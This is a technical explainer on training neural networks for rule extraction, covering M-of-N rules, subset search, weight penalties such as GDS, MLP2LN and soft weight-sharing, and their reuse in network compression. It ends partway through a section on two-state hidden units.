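# Training neural networks so that rules can be extracted from them: penalties, pruning, discretising and retraining

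## Why trained networks resist translation into rules

Rule extraction means rewriting a trained neural network, or part of one, as explicit rules that a person can read. A neural network is a set of simple numerical units joined by connections of varying strength, and training adjusts those strengths until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained network may classify new cases very well, but it is close to unreadable because what it learned is stored in hundreds or thousands of real numbers. The first method for extracting rules appeared in 1988. By 2023 there were 81, most of them suited to networks with no more than three hidden layers, according to the review *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023). Many of these methods work only if training leaves the network in a form they can handle, because of the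 arithmetic inside each unit.

### From a unit to a rule

A unit takes in several numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts a fixed amount, its bias. It then passes the total through an activation function. The outcome is the unit's activation, the number it sends onward:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − b)

The weighted sum thus has to exceed the bias b. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) uses this convention. Others, including *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996), add the bias to the sum instead, so Craven's −9 corresponds to a b of 9. Input units hold the features of the case, output units give the answer, and hidden units lie between them.

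The usual activation function in this early work was the logistic function, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when z is zero. Training needs a smooth curve because the standard algorithm, backpropagation, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. A threshold unit uses a step instead, so its activation is 1 if the weighted sum exceeds the bias and 0 otherwise.

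Suppose every input is 0 for false or 1 for true. A threshold unit then assigns 1 or 0 to each combination of inputs, just as a Boolean rule does. Craven points out that a network with discrete inputs and discrete output classes can always be described exactly by a finite set of if-then rules, because there are only finitely many possible inputs. The number of rules, and whether anyone could read them, depends on the weights.

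Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit A with four inputs, B, C, D and E. The weights on B, C and D are equal and positive, and the weight on E has the same size but is negative. Suppose that the weights are 2, 2, 2 and −2 and the bias is 3. With B, C and D all true the sum is 6, or 4 if E is true as well, and both exceed 3, so E makes no difference. With only B and C true the sum is 4, which is enough, but E would bring it down to 2. Working through the cases gives four rules:

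- If B and C and D, then A.
- If B and C and not E, then A.
- If B and D and not E, then A.
- If C and D and not E, then A.

Joining the four rules with ORs gives a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs. Each rule picks three conditions from the same list of four, so Towell and Shavlik replace them all with one: if 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, then A. This is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true. The form covers both AND, where M equals N, and OR, where M is 1. It can also be much shorter. A unit that needs any 10 of 20 equally weighted inputs can be written as a single M-of-N rule or as 184,756 AND rules.

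### The search over subsets

Unit A was easy to translate because its weights were equal. Craven works through a unit with five inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of 9. If x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false, the sum is at least 10 whatever the other inputs are, which exceeds 9, so these three conditions make a valid rule. The rule needs "not x₅" because the sum could drop to 6 without it. The complete description takes three AND rules, and careful inspection shows that they amount to "x₁, and any two of {x₂, x₃, not x₅}".

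Exact sizes matter even for weights that look negligible. Towell and Shavlik's 1991 conference paper *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* describes a unit with a bias of 10.9 and seven inputs, three with weights near 6 and four with weights near 1. Any two of the large weights add up to about 12, which exceeds the bias. One large weight and all four small ones add up to only about 10.5. The small weights therefore never change the output, and the unit is exactly equivalent to the rule "2 of {A, C, F}", where A, C and F are the inputs with large weights. If the four small weights were raised to 1.5, one large weight and the four small ones would add up to about 12.1. Describing the unit would then take three more rules of five conditions each, and "2 of {A, C, F}" alone would be wrong on 3 of the 128 possible inputs.

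Nobody can spot such effects by looking over a unit whose weights are all different. The direct remedy is a subset search, which first tests whether any single input guarantees that the sum exceeds the bias, whatever the values of the other inputs. It then tests every pair, every triple and so on, and finally deletes each rule that a shorter one already covers. On unit A, it finds five rules and deletes the one with all four conditions.

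Each further input doubles the number of subsets, so five inputs have 32, ten have 1,024 and twenty have about a million. The number of possible AND rules grows faster still. A rule may contain an input, contain its negation or leave it out, which makes 3ⁿ candidates, or about 3.5 billion for twenty inputs. Craven explains why a search on one unit needs to consider only 2ⁿ. As long as activations are never negative, an input with a positive weight can only push the unit towards "on", so its negation never helps, and the reverse holds for a negative weight. Trying the heaviest inputs first saves more work, since if the heaviest cannot switch the unit on alone, no other can. Even so, Sethi and Yoo showed in 1994 that the number of subsets to visit remains exponential. The difficulty goes beyond this one algorithm. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, cites a 1996 result by Golea that extracting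 rules from trained networks is in many cases NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large instance.

Working programs limit the search, but they can still return hundreds of rules, and those rules don't fully match the network. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule in 1988 and still got more than 400 rules for one of 23 output units. Towell and Shavlik instead capped the number of rules. They tested two molecular biology tasks, recognising promoters (short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene) and splice junctions (the points at which a cell cuts out superfluous DNA). The subset search returned 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the first task and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for the second. These rules agreed with the network on 87% and 86% of the training examples. Rules from their own M-of-N method, which groups similar weights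 and treats each group as one, agreed on 99% and 93%.

The setup of the comparison favours the M-of-N method. Towell and Shavlik call subset search their "straw man", though they add that it was the published state of the art. They also built their networks from approximate rules in the biological literature instead of starting with random weights, so the weights were loosely clustered from the start, and they state that their method requires this. An ordinary network starts without such clusters, so if extraction depends on them, training has to produce them.

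### Activations between on and off

A hidden unit with a logistic activation function can output intermediate values such as 0.45, but a rule's conditions are either true or false. For example, an output unit might receive input from three hidden units, each with a weight of 4, and turn on when the weighted sum exceeds its bias of 5. If the hidden units are always fully on or fully off, the output follows the rule "2 of {h₁, h₂, h₃}". But if all three have an activation of 0.45, the sum is 5.4 and exceeds the bias, although rounding would count every hidden unit as off. With activations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, the sum is 4.8 and falls short, although rounding would count two units as on. The rule is wrong in both cases, and changing its weights would not fix it.

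Towell and Shavlik assume that all unit activations are close to 0 or 1. They consider this a mild assumption because a steeper logistic curve comes close to a step. A sum that exceeds the bias by 0.5 gives an activation of 0.62 on the standard curve and 0.92 on a curve five times as steep. Craven disagrees, writing that hidden units in trained networks often use graded values, as do output units in problems with several classes, where the answer is the class of the most active output. Craven seems to be right about ordinary networks, because steepening the curve after training changes the function the network computes. Towell and Shavlik themselves retrain the biases with the steeper curve before they write out any rules.

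Even a small network can be hard to translate into rules. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun trained a network with five hidden units to model a robot arm and wanted rules for which joint positions keep the arm clear of the table. He judged a unit-by-unit translation difficult because the hidden units took real values and represented information jointly. He instead extracted rules for the network as a whole, each giving a permitted range for the joint angles. The first ten rules covered 30.2% of the possible positions, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. Coverage was incomplete partly because each rule describes a box, and no finite number of boxes can fill a region with a curved boundary. The network could fit that curve because its hidden units were smooth.

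### Reading the weights or querying the network

Subset search is a decompositional method, which means it extracts rules for each hidden and output unit from the unit's incoming weights, then substitutes the rules into one another until they lead from the network's inputs to its outputs. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box. It feeds in inputs, records the outputs, and fits rules or a decision tree to the results. The standard example is TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik, 1995), which grows decision trees by querying a trained network. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches, using the network's internals but stating their rules directly from inputs to outputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify Thrun's method as eclectic.

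A pedagogical method gets the same answers from any two networks that compute the same function, even if one has 3,000 weights and the other has 30. Training a network to have few weights and two-state hidden units, each with an activation always close to either the top or the bottom of its range, therefore does little for such a method directly. A penalty on the function itself can help, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe one that pushes the network's decision boundaries towards those of a decision tree. A decompositional method has to work with the network's actual weights. Thrun, who preferred to avoid such methods, says they need sparse connections and binary activations to work effectively, and notes that some of them enforce both through special training.

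Even a readable rule for a hidden unit helps a reader only if the unit stands for something in the problem. Craven objects that networks often spread one concept over many hidden units and use each hidden unit in several concepts. Rule sets extracted unit by unit also tend to grow with the size of the network, even when the function it computes is no more complicated. Both problems are reasons to want few hidden units at the end of training, as well as simple ones.

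### Accuracy, fidelity and size

The accuracy of a rule set is the share of test examples that the rules classify correctly. Its fidelity is the share on which the rules give the same answer as the network, right or wrong. Zhou writes R(x) for the rules' answer, N(x) for the network's and h(x) for the correct one, in slightly different notation:

fidelity = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ N(x))

accuracy = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ h(x))

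The rules' accuracy and their fidelity to the network limit each other. If a network is right on 95% of the examples and the rules agree with it on 97%, the rules must be right on at least 92% and can be right on at most 98%. Wherever the network errs, the rules either repeat the mistake and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. On the splice-junction examples, Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 95% of the cases it got right and on 31% of those it got wrong. Zhou concludes that the two measures serve different goals. Someone who wants an accurate and readable classifier can ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to know how a particular network works can ignore accuracy.

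Training a network for extractability also requires comparing it with one trained in the ordinary way, because a strong penalty could make the network worse and still yield rules with perfect fidelity to it.

Rule-set size, meaning the number of rules and the number of conditions in each, is a rough measure of how comprehensible the rules are. Sizes are comparable only between rule sets of the same form. Unit A, for example, can be written as one rule with four conditions or, in another form, as four rules with twelve conditions in total. Towell and Shavlik also concede that counting M-of-N rules is not straightforward.

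Setiono and Liu combined most of the remedies in a method of 1995 that Craven describes. They used a penalty to shrink the weights, pruned connections, replaced the hidden activations by a few discrete values, retrained the network to compensate, and only then extracted rules. Other methods skip or merge some of these steps. In full, the procedure runs:

1. Choose the rule form, which fixes the values that weights and activations may take.
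2. Penalise weights and activations that stray from those values during training.
3. Prune the connections and units that the network can do without.
4. Discretise the remaining weights and activations.
5. Retrain to win back the accuracy lost in pruning and rounding.
6. Read off a rule for each unit and combine the rules.
7. Test the rules for accuracy, fidelity and size on examples that played no part in the training.

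## Penalties that pull weights to a few values

Many different sets of weights can fit the same training examples about equally well, and only a few of them are easy to translate into rules. A penalty term steers training towards those few. It is an amount added to the training error that grows as the network departs from a desired form, so that training minimises

total cost = error on the examples + λ × penalty

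The factor λ is the penalty strength. Backpropagation changes each weight according to the slope of the total cost, so the penalty pulls on every weight at every step. The error also pulls on each weight, and the weight settles where the two pulls cancel.

### From rule form to target values

An M-of-N rule gives its conditions equal weight. Suppose a threshold unit has N inputs with weight c, one for each condition, and all its other inputs have weight 0. The unit then switches on when more than b/c of the conditions hold, where b is the bias. A negated condition has weight −c, and the bias drops by c to compensate. AND and OR rules need only the same three values, because they are special cases of the M-of-N form. Blasig (1993), in *GDS*, cites a textbook result that threshold units with weights of −1, 0 and 1 and whole-number thresholds can compute any Boolean function if the hidden layer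 is large enough. Restricting the weights to three values may therefore require extra hidden units, but the network can still represent any rule.

The size of c matters when the activation function is smooth. With c at 1 and the bias halfway between two counts, the sum is only 0.5 above or below the bias, which is too little to switch a logistic unit fully on or off. Blasig therefore sets c to 6. Duch, Adamczak and Grabczewski (1997), in *Extraction of crisp logical rules using constrained backpropagation networks*, keep c at 1 and multiply the sum by a slope β that rises during training. A weight of 1 at slope 6 has the same effect as a weight of 6 at slope 1. Soft weight-sharing, which Nowlan and Hinton describe in *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, learns the values during training instead of fixing them in advance. Learned values are enough for an M-of-N rule because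 the rule depends only on the ratio b/c.

### Decay towards zero

The oldest of these penalties is squared weight decay, which adds ½λw² to the error for each weight w, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This pulls each weight towards zero with a force of λw, which shrinks along with the weight. Nowlan and Hinton explain that the error pulls against the penalty, so a weight that has little effect on the error decays, while one that the network depends on stays away from zero.

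Suppose the error is lowest when a weight w equals a, and rises by ½(w − a)² as w moves away from a. Squared decay then leaves the weight at a/(1 + λ), so every weight shrinks by the same proportion and none reaches zero. With λ at 0.1, a weight that would have been 2 ends at 1.82, and one that would have been 0.1 ends at 0.091.

Ishikawa's structural learning with forgetting, set out in full in 1996, penalises the absolute value |w| instead, and also has a penalty on hidden units. The slope of |w| is 1 for positive weights and −1 for negative ones, so the pull has the same strength λ however small the weight becomes. In the same example, the weight of 2 ends at 1.9 and the weight of 0.1 ends at exactly zero, as does any weight that would have been smaller than λ without the penalty. The two penalties also differ when two inputs always agree. A weight of 2 on one input then has the same effect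 as a weight of 1 on each. The sum of absolute values is 2 in both cases, but the sum of squares is 4 in the first and 2 in the second, so squared decay spreads the weight over both inputs and puts a redundant condition into the rule.

Researchers used constant decay to extract rules from early on. Ishikawa and Yamamoto (1994), in the journal *The Brain & Neural Networks*, used it to find Boolean functions that separate edible from poisonous mushrooms. However, constant decay also keeps shrinking the weights the network needs, which raises the error. Ishikawa therefore added a stage of selective forgetting, in which only weights below a cut-off decay. Watanabe (1997) addressed the same problem by making forgetting depend on the learning error or on how active a hidden unit is.

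A third option is to use a penalty whose pull fades for large weights. Hinton notes in his lecture slides that a penalty with negligible effect on large weights sometimes works better, and gives the form w²/(k + w²), where k is a constant. With k = 1 and the usual factor of λ/2, the pull is λw/(1 + w²)², which is λ/4 at a weight of 1 and about λ/1,000 at 10. Setiono's pruning penalty contains a term of this kind.

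All three kinds of decay reduce the number of connections, but none makes the surviving weights equal. Extracting rules from a unit with surviving weights of 1.9, 3.2, 0.7, 4.1 and 2.6 still requires a subset search.

### GDS: decay below a cut-off, attraction above it

Blasig's GDS ("gradient descent generation of symbolic classification rules") adds a penalty that pulls weights towards a common size. Its units use the activation function tanh, which runs from −1 to 1. Blasig treats a unit as equivalent to a threshold unit if its total input, including the bias, is always above 3 or below −3. To guarantee this, the weights must be −6, 0 or 6 and the biases odd multiples of 3.

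For example, a tanh unit can represent the rule "at least 4 of 5" on inputs of 0 and 1 with a weight of 6 on each input and a bias of −21. Four true conditions give a sum of 24 − 21 = 3, and three give 18 − 21 = −3. Five give 9, and two or fewer give −9 or less. Each true condition adds 6, and the bias centres the step from three to four on zero, so no combination of inputs gives a sum between −3 and 3. Tanh returns about 0.995 at 3 and −0.995 at −3.

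Biases as large as 21 can slow training down or block it altogether. Blasig therefore restricts the bias itself to −3 or 3 and gives the network some extra inputs that always equal 1. Three of these with weights of −6 contribute −18, which together with a bias of −3 makes −21. The penalties are then

bias penalty = | 3 − |b| |

weight penalty = |w| if |w| is below the cut-off θ, and | 6 − |w| | otherwise

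Both are absolute values, so every pull has the constant strength λ. A weight whose magnitude is below the cut-off moves towards 0, and one whose magnitude is above it moves towards 6 or −6, whichever has the same sign.

The cut-off decides which connections survive, and Blasig lowers it during training. Weights start at random values between −0.5 and 0.5, and the cut-off starts at 1.5, so at first the penalty pulls every weight towards zero. It pulls a weight towards 6 only if reducing the error has pushed that weight past the cut-off. After every 100 training patterns the cut-off is multiplied by 0.995, which halves it after about 13,800 patterns. Blasig reasons that by then the superfluous weights have already decayed, and a lower cut-off can admit weights that the task needs but that grow slowly. He observed that weights above the cut-off quickly reached 6 or −6 and seldom came back.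 The number of nonzero weights therefore grows during training, so the length of training affects the length of the rules.

The penalty strength λ changes with the classification error during training. It starts at zero so that the network first learns the task. Every 100 patterns, it rises by 0.001 if the error is below a tolerance L and falls by 0.001 if the error is above L, but never goes below zero. Blasig recommends setting L slightly above the error that a network can reach without a penalty, which in practice means training such a network first. With this schedule, the user chooses how much error to accept instead of choosing λ, which has no obvious meaning.

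Blasig decides when to stop training by periodically rounding the weights in a copy of the network to the target values and scoring the copy on validation examples. The network with continuous weights may keep improving while its rounded copy gets worse, and only the rounded copy corresponds to the rules.

Blasig tested the method on the splice-junction task of the previous section. The network had 240 inputs for 60 DNA positions (four per position, one for each nucleotide), 20 hidden units and two outputs, with about 5,000 adjustable numbers in all. He used 30% of some 3,200 samples for training, 10% for validation and 60% for testing. GDS misclassified 6.75% of the test samples and plain backpropagation 6.77%, a difference of less than one sample. The knowledge-based networks of Towell and Shavlik, which start from biological rules, had an error of 6.32%. Blasig refers to a public data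 repository for the comparison, so the other methods may not have used the same split. All but 61 of the weights had gone to zero, and three of the 20 hidden units remained:

- Unit 2 is on if at least 4 nucleotides match GTAXG in the five positions after the candidate point. X stands for any nucleotide and always matches, so this amounts to 3 of the other 4.
- Unit 11 is on if the three positions before the point read YAG, where Y is C or T.
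- Unit 17 is on if there is a G directly before or directly after the point.

As the paper prints the rules, a point is a junction from coding to superfluous DNA if units 2 and 11 are on, and a junction in the other direction if unit 17 is on and unit 2 is off. These rules can't be quite right. If nucleotides were random and equally common, about 40% of ordinary positions would satisfy the second rule, but Blasig reports an error of 6.71% on ordinary positions. Swapping units 11 and 17 in the two rules gives an expected error of about 7%, so the paper probably contains a slip. Finding it took a few lines of arithmetic, and would have been impossible with 5,000 real-valued weights.

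The second test used 14 economic time series to predict whether German interest rates would rise or fall over six months. An extra layer with two units per series turned the real-valued inputs into conditions such as "treasury bond yields above 7.36%", and training adjusted the cut points along with the other parameters. GDS set 90% of the weights to zero and again kept three hidden units. Its test error was 25%, against about 20% for an ordinary network with ten hidden units. The test set was a fifth of only 226 examples, or about 45, so the gap amounts to two or three cases. The ordinary network also received the raw inputs, so some of the extra error may come from cutting the inputs into intervals and not from the penalty.

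### MLP2LN: one formula with three wells

Duch and colleagues call their method MLP2LN, for the conversion of a multilayer perceptron (the standard layered network) into a logical network. Where Blasig switches between two pulls at a cut-off, they use a single smooth formula. Each weight W contributes

(λ₁/2)W² + (λ₂/2)W²(W² − 1)²

The first part is squared decay. The second part is zero when W is −1, 0 or 1 and positive everywhere else, so its graph has three wells. The slope of the whole is

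λ₁W + λ₂W(W² − 1)(3W² − 1)

Without decay (λ₁ = 0), the slope is zero at the bottoms of the wells and at W = ±0.577, where 3W² = 1. The points at ±0.577 are the boundaries between the wells. If the error exerts no pull, a weight of 0.55 decreases to 0 and a weight of 0.60 increases to 1.

Decay moves both the watershed and the upper well. Setting the slope to zero and dividing by W leaves a quadratic equation in W², with the solutions

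W² = (2 ± √(1 − 3λ₁/λ₂)) / 3

The plus sign gives the bottom of the upper well, and the minus sign gives the watershed. For weak decay, the bottom lies at about 1 − λ₁/(4λ₂). When λ₁ reaches a third of λ₂, the square root is zero and the two points meet. Beyond that, the upper well no longer exists and the penalty pulls every weight to zero.

| λ₁/λ₂ | Watershed | Bottom of the upper well |
|---|---|---|
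| 0 | 0.577 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.623 | 0.972 |
| 0.2 | 0.675 | 0.937 |
| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.879 |
| 1/3 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| above 1/3 | none | none |

The ratio also determines which conditions end up in a rule. Suppose training has brought three weights of a unit to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.65, and only the penalty changes them from then on. With λ₁/λ₂ at 0.1, all three lie above the watershed and move up towards 1, so the rule has three conditions. At 0.2, the third weight lies below the watershed and decays, which leaves two conditions. Both remain at 0.3, where the watershed is 0.749. Above 1/3, all three weights decay and the rule disappears.

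Duch and colleagues avoid the conflict between the two terms by using them one after the other. Duch, Adamczak and colleagues (2000), in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, give a full schedule, which trains one hidden unit at a time:

1. Start with λ₁ at 0.00001, λ₂ at zero and the slope β at 1, and train as long as the error falls.
2. Multiply λ₁ by 10, add 1 to β and train again. Repeat until the error rises sharply.
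3. Reduce λ₁ slightly, until the error is back at its previous level.
4. Give λ₂ the value of λ₁ and set λ₁ to zero. Raise λ₂ and β slowly until every weight is within 0.05 of −1, 0 or 1.
5. Round the weights, set β to about 1,000 and read off the rule.
6. Freeze the unit, add another and train it on the remaining data.

Duch's lecture pages *Understanding the data* add that a sharp rise in the error typically means a more than fivefold increase, and that weights below 0.1 are removed before step 4. The formula shows why decay has to end at step 4. If λ₁ stayed on when λ₂ was set to the same value, the ratio would be 1 and every weight would collapse. Even a ratio of 0.2 would leave the surviving weights at 0.937, outside the tolerance of 0.05.

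The weights should be small before λ₂ is turned on, because the pull in this formula grows with the fifth power of a large weight. At W = 4 it reaches 2,820 times λ₂, enough to move the weight far past its target in a single step.

### The iris and mushroom rules

The standard demonstration uses the petal and sepal lengths and widths of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species. MLP2LN first has to turn these real-valued measurements into conditions. It uses a pair of units for each interval, one switching on at the lower end and the other at the upper end, and training adjusts the two end points. The rule units above these pairs then receive inputs close to 0 or 1.

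At the start of the run Duch and colleagues describe, λ₁ was 0.00001 and β was 1. The largest weight was about 4 after 20 passes through the data and about 13 after 400. The boundaries between the species were still blurred. Another 200 passes followed with λ₁ at 0.001 and β at 3, and then 200 more with λ₁ at zero and λ₂ at 0.01. Finally they set the weights to ±1 and β to 10,000, which turned the blurred boundaries into sharp lines. Only petal length and petal width still had nonzero weights:

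- If the petal is shorter than 2.55 cm, the flower is Iris setosa.
- If the petal is wider than 1.66 cm, it is Iris virginica.
- If the petal is longer than 2.55 cm and narrower than 1.66 cm, it is Iris versicolor.

These rules classify 147 of the 150 flowers correctly. The 1997 paper reports 98.7%, or 148 flowers, for two rules with three conditions in total. Both figures are for flowers used in training, so they measure how well the rules summarise the data and are weak evidence of how accurately the rules would classify new flowers.

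Duch's lecture pages present another version, in which the intervals are fixed beforehand and the effect of the penalty is easier to see. The network has one unit per species and twelve inputs, with inputs for small, medium and large on each of the four measurements. After 1,000 passes, all 36 weights were within 0.05 of their targets, and only six were near 1. The unit for versicolor has a weight of 1 on "medium petal length" and on "medium petal width" and a threshold of 2, so both inputs must be on. The units for setosa and virginica each have two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1, which makes them OR rules.

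The mushroom data are a harder test, with 8,124 specimens and 22 features that give 118 true-or-false inputs. A single rule from MLP2LN classifies a mushroom as poisonous unless its odour is almond, anise or none. It makes about 120 errors (98.52% accuracy). Also classifying mushrooms with a green spore print as poisonous reduces the errors to 48, and four rules with six features make none. The task suits the method because the features are already symbolic and odour alone is enough to classify almost all the specimens correctly.

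Duch and colleagues advise making the penalty λ₁ as large as the error allows for a rough description with few rules, and lowering it for a more accurate description with more rules. They also show where lowering it stops being useful. On records of 106 patients with suspected appendicitis, the first unit gave two simple rules that were right in 91.5% of cases. A second unit added two more rules, one covering two patients and the other a single patient, which they suspect describe noise.

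The method fails on some data at any setting. On 536 records of four liver and gallbladder disorders, MLP2LN produced 49 rules that were correct on 83.5% of the training cases but only 63.2% of the test cases. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the answer of the most similar known case, reached 82.8% on the same test. Duch and colleagues conclude that the boundaries between these disorders are too complex for logical rules. Because the penalty still produced rules, the failure was visible only in the test score.

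### Soft weight-sharing: clusters without fixed targets

GDS and MLP2LN fix the target values before training starts. Nowlan and Hinton had a different purpose, which was to help large networks generalise from few examples, and they let the targets adapt. They assume that the weights come from a mixture of several Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Distribution j has a centre μⱼ, a width σⱼ and a share πⱼ of the weights. The penalty on a weight w is the negative logarithm of its probability density under the mixture:

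penalty = −log Σⱼ πⱼ N(w; μⱼ, σⱼ²)

Here N is the Gaussian density. Weights in a dense cluster are probable and therefore cheap. The slope of the penalty is

Σⱼ rⱼ(w − μⱼ)/σⱼ²

where rⱼ, the responsibility of distribution j, is the probability that the weight came from it. Training adjusts the centres, widths and shares together with the weights.

Suppose a weight of 1.2 lies between two equally common distributions centred on 0 and 2, each with a width of 0.5. The distribution around 2 has a responsibility of 0.83 and the one around 0 has 0.17, so the net pull on the weight is about 1.9 towards 2. If the widths shrink to 0.2, the distribution around 2 has almost all the responsibility and the pull grows to 20. A weight can therefore still change clusters early in training, but hardly can once the widths have shrunk.

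Nowlan and Hinton tested soft weight-sharing on a network that had to tell whether a ten-bit pattern had shifted left or right. With 100 training examples, plain backpropagation got 67.3% of the test cases right. Stopping training early gave 83.5%, and weight elimination (a decay that spares large weights) gave 89.8%. Soft weight-sharing with ten distributions reached 97.1%. The final weights formed five distinct clusters, none of them at zero. Decay towards zero therefore did not suit this task, which may explain why weight elimination did worse.

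Soft weight-sharing also gave the lowest error on a second task, predicting yearly sunspot numbers, but the final weights looked like one narrow and one broad distribution, both centred on zero. This is no better for rule extraction than ordinary decay, because the large weights in the broad distribution have no common value. The method forms clusters where they help to fit the examples with a low penalty, but it does not guarantee that the clusters will be narrow or few.

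Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, used soft weight-sharing to prepare networks for rule extraction. The penalty gave an ordinary network the clustered weights that Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method requires, so the network didn't have to be built from existing rules. The extracted rules generalised better than those of C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees and rules directly from the examples, and Craven and Shavlik judged them reasonably comprehensible. This comparison supports the approach more strongly than a low network error alone would, because it shows a benefit from training a network first.

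### Constant and fading pulls

The penalties differ in how firmly they hold a weight at its target. Let g be the strength of the error's pull on that weight. Under a constant pull, as in Ishikawa's decay and GDS, the weight stays exactly at its target as long as g is smaller than λ. In a computer it oscillates slightly around the target, but rounding removes this. Under a pull that fades near the target, the weight settles where the penalty's pull equals g, which is away from the target unless g is zero.

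In MLP2LN without decay, the penalty's pull on a weight near 1 or −1 is about 4λ₂ times the weight's distance from that value, but near 0 it is only about λ₂ times the distance. With λ₂ at 0.01 and g at 0.001, a weight rests about 0.025 from 1 or about 0.1 from 0. Holding it within 0.05 of 0 takes a λ₂ some 20 times as large as g, which is why the schedule keeps raising λ₂ until the end. Between 0 and the watershed the penalty's pull never exceeds 0.2λ₂, so a stronger pull from the error moves the weight past the watershed and into the next well.

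| Penalty | Pull on a weight w | Weights it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Squared decay | λw, towards 0 | Many small weights, seldom exactly 0 |
| Absolute-value decay | λ, towards 0 | Many zeros, and other weights of unequal size |
| GDS | λ, towards 0 below the cut-off and ±6 above it | 0 and ±6 |
| MLP2LN | λ₁w + λ₂w(w² − 1)(3w² − 1) | Close to 0 and ±1 |
| Soft weight-sharing | Σⱼ rⱼ(w − μⱼ)/σⱼ² | Clusters around centres found in training |

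The constant pull seems better for extracting rules, because it gives exact values at a moderate penalty strength. There is little experimental evidence either way. According to Duch's lecture pages, different penalties make "not much difference in practice", but the pages include no comparison, and MLP2LN rounds its weights at the end anyway.

Two failures are easy to recognise from the weights. If the penalty is too strong too early, all the weights decay to zero. The outputs then hardly depend on the inputs, and the error jumps to roughly that of always guessing the most common class. Both schedules guard against this by starting with little or no penalty and checking the error whenever the penalty rises. In the opposite failure, weights stall between targets, where the pull of the error balances the pull of the penalty. A histogram of the weights then shows many values around 0.4 or 0.7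 (or around 3, in GDS), and the rounded network scores well below the continuous one. In GDS this can happen if the tolerance L is lower than the error a network with three weight values can achieve. The error stays above L, so λ keeps falling back towards zero and the penalty stays too weak to pull the weights to their targets. Blasig remarks that such a conflict may mean the task needs another type of rule.

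Steep activation functions cause a third problem. Duch and colleagues point out that when β is large, only examples very close to a boundary affect the weights, so training almost stops. They advise ending training at that point, extracting the rules and adjusting the rules' intervals directly.

### The same penalties in network compression

Researchers returned to these penalties when networks grew too large for mobile devices. A network whose weights take only a few values needs little storage, since each weight can be stored as a short code for its value. Ullrich, Meeds and Welling (2017), in *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression*, took trained networks and retrained them with Nowlan and Hinton's penalty. They used 17 distributions, fixed one at zero with a share of 99.9%, and spread the other 16 evenly over the range of the weights. After retraining, they set each weight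 to the centre of the distribution most responsible for it.

The usual procedure at the time was to prune first and then round, and a weight that had been set to zero or assigned to a cluster could not be reassigned. With soft weight-sharing, both assignments can change during retraining. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, the method removed 96% of the weights in the first layer, 90% in the second and 18% in the last. The compressed network took up one 64th of the original space, and its accuracy fell from 98.11% to 98.06%. In a second digit network, the 17 distributions merged until about six were left.

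Ullrich and colleagues met the same two failures as the rule extractors, in a new form. If the distributions narrow too quickly, some weights remain between clusters. Once a distribution has almost no width, it pulls so strongly that a weight in the wrong cluster can never leave. They add another penalty to keep the widths from reaching zero. The method also has many settings. An automatic search over 13 of them found good results, but the best settings had little in common, so the search revealed no general way to choose them.

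In *Improved Bayesian Compression* (2017), Federici, Ullrich and Welling proposed combining soft weight-sharing with another method that pruned more weights but could not round them. *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020) lists soft weight-sharing as one way to cluster weights.

Good compression does not make a network readable. The first layer of Ullrich and colleagues' digit network had about 235,000 weights. Compression left 4% of them, so each of the layer's 300 hidden units still had about 31 inputs on average. Each input is the brightness of a single pixel, and the penalty does not push the hidden units towards having only two states. By contrast, Blasig's splice-junction network had 61 nonzero weights in total, and its inputs were the letters of the genetic code.

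## Making hidden units two-state

A hidden unit whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 can still have many different activations. The networks in *Learning M-of-N Concepts for Medical Diagnosis Using Neural Networks* (Hayashi, Setiono and Yoshida, 2000) had weights with magnitudes close to 1, but their hidden units still applied tanh or another S-shaped function to the weighted sum of their inputs. Suppose a tanh unit has five inputs, each −1 for false or 1 for true, with weights of 1 and a bias of 0. Its sum is positive when at least three conditions are true, so the obvious rule is "at least 3 of 5". But three true conditions give an activation of 0.76 and four give 0.995, and a unit in the next layer may respond differently to the two values.

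Weights of 6, as in GDS, make hidden units two-state when the inputs are true or false, because they keep every sum well away from the threshold. No weight is large enough to do this for a measurement such as petal width, because a flower whose width is close enough to the cut-off still produces an activation in the middle of the range. Training therefore has to act on the activations as well as the weights.

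### One threshold or several intervals

An extraction method can also accept graded activations, cut each unit's range into intervals and treat each interval as a condition, but this makes the rules longer. For example, if a unit counts how many of five conditions are true, a single cut between two and three gives "at least 3 of 5", which is ten AND rules with three conditions each. A second cut between three and four adds a middle interval for "exactly 3 of 5". That takes ten AND rules with five conditions each, because every rule must also state that the other two conditions are false.

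The numbers of intervals also multiply across hidden units, so four units with one cut each have 16 combinations of intervals, and four units with two cuts each have 81. In the worst case, every combination that occurs needs its own rule.

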